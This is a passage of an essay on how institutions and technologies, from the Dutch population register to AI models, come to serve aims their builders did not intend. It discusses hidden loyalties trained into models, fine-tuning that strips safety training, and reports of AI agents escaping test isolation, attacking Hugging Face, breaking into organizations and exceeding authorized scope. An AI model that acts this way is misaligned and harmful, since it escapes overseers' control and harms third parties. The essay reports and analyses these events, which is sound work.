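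The refugees provide better evidence. Jews who had fled to the Netherlands from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although they had fewer friends and less money there. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many of them avoided registration. But the refugees had also seen what the Nazis did, which may have made them quicker to hide. The register seems to have made the killing more thorough, though nobody can say by how much.

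Seltzer and Anderson also found that, in the twentieth-century cases they studied, professional zeal and the chance to advance a project did more than ideology, patriotism or fear to motivate the statisticians and registrars who helped. Lentz finally had a government that wanted his card. *The administrative concealment of the fate of the persecuted Jews* (2022) describes a later stage, when Dutch agencies had to destroy or conceal data they had recorded on the occupiers' orders, because the records could reveal what had happened to the deportees. Whoever takes over such a system may therefore need few staff who share their aims, as long as the existing staff take pride in keeping good records.

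A register can also change purpose without an invasion. In the 1930s Belgian officials in Rwanda used one to assign people fixed identities as Hutu or Tutsi, mainly to favour the Tutsi. They kept it when they switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, independent Rwanda inherited it, and organizers of the 1994 genocide used it to plan killings. In the United States, the use of census data changed when the country went to war, under the same president and the same Census Bureau. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the bureau published figures on Japanese Americans, and it later gave the army maps showing how many lived on each city block. Even before Congress suspended the law protecting individuals' confidential records, the bureau's director was willing to let the military check them.

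*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that human misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended. The Dutch register is a good example, since a less accurate one would have done less harm.

### Sincere and wrong

A builder can keep control of a system, want the right thing and still get a different result, as Nyerere did with his villages. In the 1980s Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, turned from trying to imitate human intelligence to designing tools that would help people work together. With Fernando Flores, a former Chilean politician, he created the Coordinator, a program in which employees labelled each message, for example as a request or a promise, so that both sides knew what to expect. An essay in Boston Review (2024) recounts that critics accused it of reinforcing hierarchy, because labelled and tracked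 promises are useful to managers.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made this criticism in her 1994 paper *Do Categories Have Politics?*, titled after Winner's essay. Winograd replied that people who coordinate beyond a small group need some explicit shared structure. Both had a point, since a team of five can do without labelled promises, but a company of five thousand can't rely on everyone remembering who promised what. According to the Boston Review essay, the result wasn't inevitable, because a social movement could have used the same software. But companies bought it, so their purposes shaped its use more than Winograd's did.

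### AI that obeys whoever holds it

The German occupiers of the Netherlands still needed clerks to copy the cards, Dutch policemen to make many of the arrests and railwaymen to run the trains. Some of these people protected victims by refusing to take part or by warning them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) what happens to this protection if software can do such work.

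They describe three dangers. A head of state or a company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army or a government then adopts, and its users might not detect it. A few people could have sole access to the AI systems best at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each of whom will obey with a probability of 95 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If machines that always obey replace 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The first figure is too low, because real officers watch one another and a coup can survive a few refusals. But removing people who might refuse makes a seizure of power more likely under almost any assumptions.

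The danger depends on AI reliable enough to replace soldiers and officials, which no army has yet. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the strongest abilities. They also want governments to buy from more than one supplier.

Anthropic has adopted much of this reasoning. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training to describe how the model should behave. The company writes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and it wants Claude to refuse to help, as one of those people might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether it remains accountable, and whether the person is acting openly.

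This is an unusual attempt to write an intention into the machine itself, but the Dutch case shows its limits. Anthropic writes the constitution and can revise it. It covers Claude models on general release, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A new owner may also be able to undo the training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A thief or a government with a copy of a model could do the same, whereas an occupier who seizes a population register cannot extract information about religion that was never recorded.

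No public evidence shows whether Claude would refuse to help with a real seizure of power, but there is evidence that its training can hinder a government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a developer would hold to its aims against a powerful customer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the facts from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused,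 and on March 3 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public views on AI safety, had prompted the designation.

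The majority held that the law behind the surviving designation did not require a hostile motive, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The government had shown that Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The majority accepted that a model's refusal during combat could lead to deaths. It also held that Claude's training could constrain the military even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court therefore judged Anthropic by what its product might do rather than by what its makers wanted, as critics judge large systems. The dissenting judge thought that the law did require malicious intent.

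Anthropic says the refusal lost it billions of dollars in business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* stresses that this is the company's own figure, not one set by a court. The loss did not ruin the company, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to the same newspaper.

It is less clear what the refusal achieved. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC on November 20 that it did not use Claude for "war activities". But CNBC had also reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks and said it included similar limits. Anthropic's aims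 therefore changed which company supplied the military, but it is not publicly known whether they changed what the military does with AI.

The government also has a serious argument. Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the army behaves. If the company could forbid any lawful operation it disliked, it would hold a private veto over national defence. But if the ruling stands, a government can shut out a supplier because of the limits the supplier puts on its own product. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that this gives the department's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anyone who worries about concentrated power has reason to dislike both results and to want legislators to decide what the military may do with AI.

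The case was unfinished in late November 2026, with the California ruling standing and the other designation still in force. On November 18 the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear it anyway, because the full court had overturned pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

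### Pledges, pauses and an accord

Although Anthropic resisted its customer, it weakened a safety commitment because of competition. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day Hegseth issued his ultimatum. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now promises to publish roadmaps and risk reports instead.

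A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and the new policy keeps the promise only when pausing is easy. The original pledge would have mattered most in a close race, when the company was most likely to drop it. Google made a similar retreat in 2025, when it removed a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Neither company broke a law or a contract by changing its policy.

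Developers paused some work in 2026, but mostly after accidents. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, and it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around its network limits in September, OpenAI paused all tool-using work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

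These decisions changed what the companies did and, at the least, delayed an OpenAI product. No law required the pauses, and Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge, so a company can show restraint without being bound by a pledge. But the companies also had reason to fear lawsuits, investigators and lost customers, so the pauses aren't clear evidence of goodwill. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting its largest training run.

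On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to do the same, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Evaluators may make a company more honest, but they don't slow it down much, so the leaders adopted the part of the plan that weakened them least against their rivals. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model. That doesn't make Amodei insincere, because he had argued that companies should slow down together. Coordination is harder to arrange, partly because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law.

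On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The companies gave up very little by signing, and it is too early to say whether any of them will act differently because of it. The signers' intentions may well be good, but a successor who doesn't share them could abandon the accord without having to repeal a law.

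### Writing the aim into the boiler

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, offers the best case that people can make their aims last. The sociologist Max Weber used "rationalization" for the growing role of calculation and control in modern life, which he expected to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. Feenberg thinks Weber, Ellul and others mistook one kind of technology for technology in general. Engineers usually have several workable designs for any problem, and social interests determine which one they choose. People the designers ignored can therefore get their own interests built into the design, which Feenberg calls democratic rationalization.

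His example is the steamboat. Early American boats often exploded because owners bought thin boilers and ran them too hard. Philadelphia asked experts for a safer design after several deadly accidents in 1816, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute gave Congress detailed recommendations. Owners objected to the cost and pointed out that passengers kept buying tickets. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, after about 5,000 people had died. The law required measures such as thicker boiler walls and safety valves, and the accident rate fell sharply.

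Feenberg calls such a standard a "technical code", a social decision that becomes part of the object. Before 1852, a careful owner who paid for a thicker boiler had to charge more than his rivals or earn less. Afterwards his rivals had to buy one too, so caring about his passengers no longer put him at a disadvantage. The thicker wall also stayed on the boat when he sold it. The code therefore dealt with three of the ways intentions fail, since it bound rivals, passed to new owners and did not depend on a promise.

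It did not make boats safe by itself. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, carrying far more passengers than it was allowed, exploded on the Mississippi after a hurried boiler repair, and more than a thousand people died.

Feenberg uses child labour to answer the objection that such rules ruin the industries they govern. In an 1844 debate on a factory bill, Sir James Graham warned Parliament that shorter hours for women and children would be "fatal" in the race with foreign competitors. Parliament limited hours anyway, and industry adapted by working adults more intensively and, later, by using a better-educated workforce. Feenberg argues that designers can often satisfy several demands with one design. This seems too optimistic as a general rule, since child labour ended partly because Britain was rich and growing, and some safety rules cost money. But Graham's prediction was wrong, and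 it closely resembles the claim that no country can restrain its AI companies without falling behind its rivals.

Feenberg doubts that laws are enough. He writes that legal forms stay hollow unless they come out of the experience of people resisting a technology. In the 1980s, AIDS patients won access to experimental drugs because many of them already belonged to gay rights networks and could confront doctors together. French telephone subscribers turned the Minitel, a home terminal meant for looking things up, into a way to chat. Members of each group could reach one another, which people rejected by a hidden score usually can't do.

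AI is harder to regulate than boilers were, partly because many of its harms are less visible than an explosion. Congress also had 36 years to write a rule for a machine that changed slowly, while AI developers release new models every few months.

### Audits, appeals and the overseer's power

Legislators have begun to turn voluntary commitments into binding ones. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge. But a company that kept such a pledge in its published framework and ignored it could now be fined.

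OpenAI's history suggests that legal commitments matter. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a charitable purpose that state officials could enforce. When it planned to free its business from the non-profit's control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California were able to intervene. In 2025 it agreed to leave the non-profit in control, though with only about a quarter of the shares. The founders' purpose survived in a weaker form because OpenAI couldn't change it without outside consent.

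Audits help only if auditors can report bad results without losing work. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with hundreds of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories reduced pollution. If the companies in the White House accord pick and pay their own auditors, they will have roughly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

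A right of appeal can fail in the same way. From about 2013 the Dutch tax authority, trying to stop fraud, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It demanded back everything they had received, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid sum. A risk-scoring program treated not having Dutch nationality as a warning sign, and in 2018 the benefits office still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. Many parents appealed, but the highest administrative court upheld the policy of full repayment until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

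Having learned from the war, the Dutch state removed religion from the population register and left the records with the municipalities instead of in one central office. Seltzer and Anderson consider not collecting sensitive facts to be the ultimate safeguard. They warn that legal protections work well in normal times but that governments set them aside or ignore them in a crisis. Other protections make abuse harder. For example, the organizers of one survey kept the file linking names to answers in a foreign country, out of reach of their own courts. But nobody can know in advance which facts will be dangerous. Even with religion removed, the benefits office did its damage with nationality. The campaign group Bits of Freedom, in *We are not our data* (2026), complains that the government now accepts the drawbacks of centralizing data because centralization is efficient for the majority.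 It argues that officials should design systems to accommodate exceptions from the start.

All these remedies need an enforcer, and the enforcer can become a new centre of power. Congress had to create federal inspectors to make the boiler law work. The auditors Duflo studied were more honest because a central fund paid them. An agency that can examine every leading AI model and block its release would know more about the technology than any single company, and a government that captured the agency would have a powerful tool.

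The boiler inspectors did not become tyrants, mainly because their job was narrow. They could take away a captain's licence, but they had no say in what he read or how he voted. Oversight of a general-purpose model is harder to keep narrow. A model drafts contracts, gives medical advice and writes software, so an agency with authority over everything it does would have some authority over all of those activities.

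A weak overseer is no safer than a strong one. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to oversee counterterrorism programmes, including the surveillance that Edward Snowden later exposed. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to act. An overseer needs enough independence to survive a hostile president, but that independence also makes the overseer harder for voters to correct.

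Separating powers is the usual way to manage this, but it worked only in part in the Anthropic case. A judge in California told the department that it had broken the law, but judges in Washington let it exclude the company anyway. Supervision of AI could be divided in the same way, with medical regulators judging medical uses, labour inspectors judging hiring tools, courts hearing appeals and a small technical body testing the underlying models. No single office could then control everything a model does, but responsibility would have gaps. A woman whose insurer, employer and clinic all relied on the same mistaken model might win against the clinic and still have to start again with the other two.
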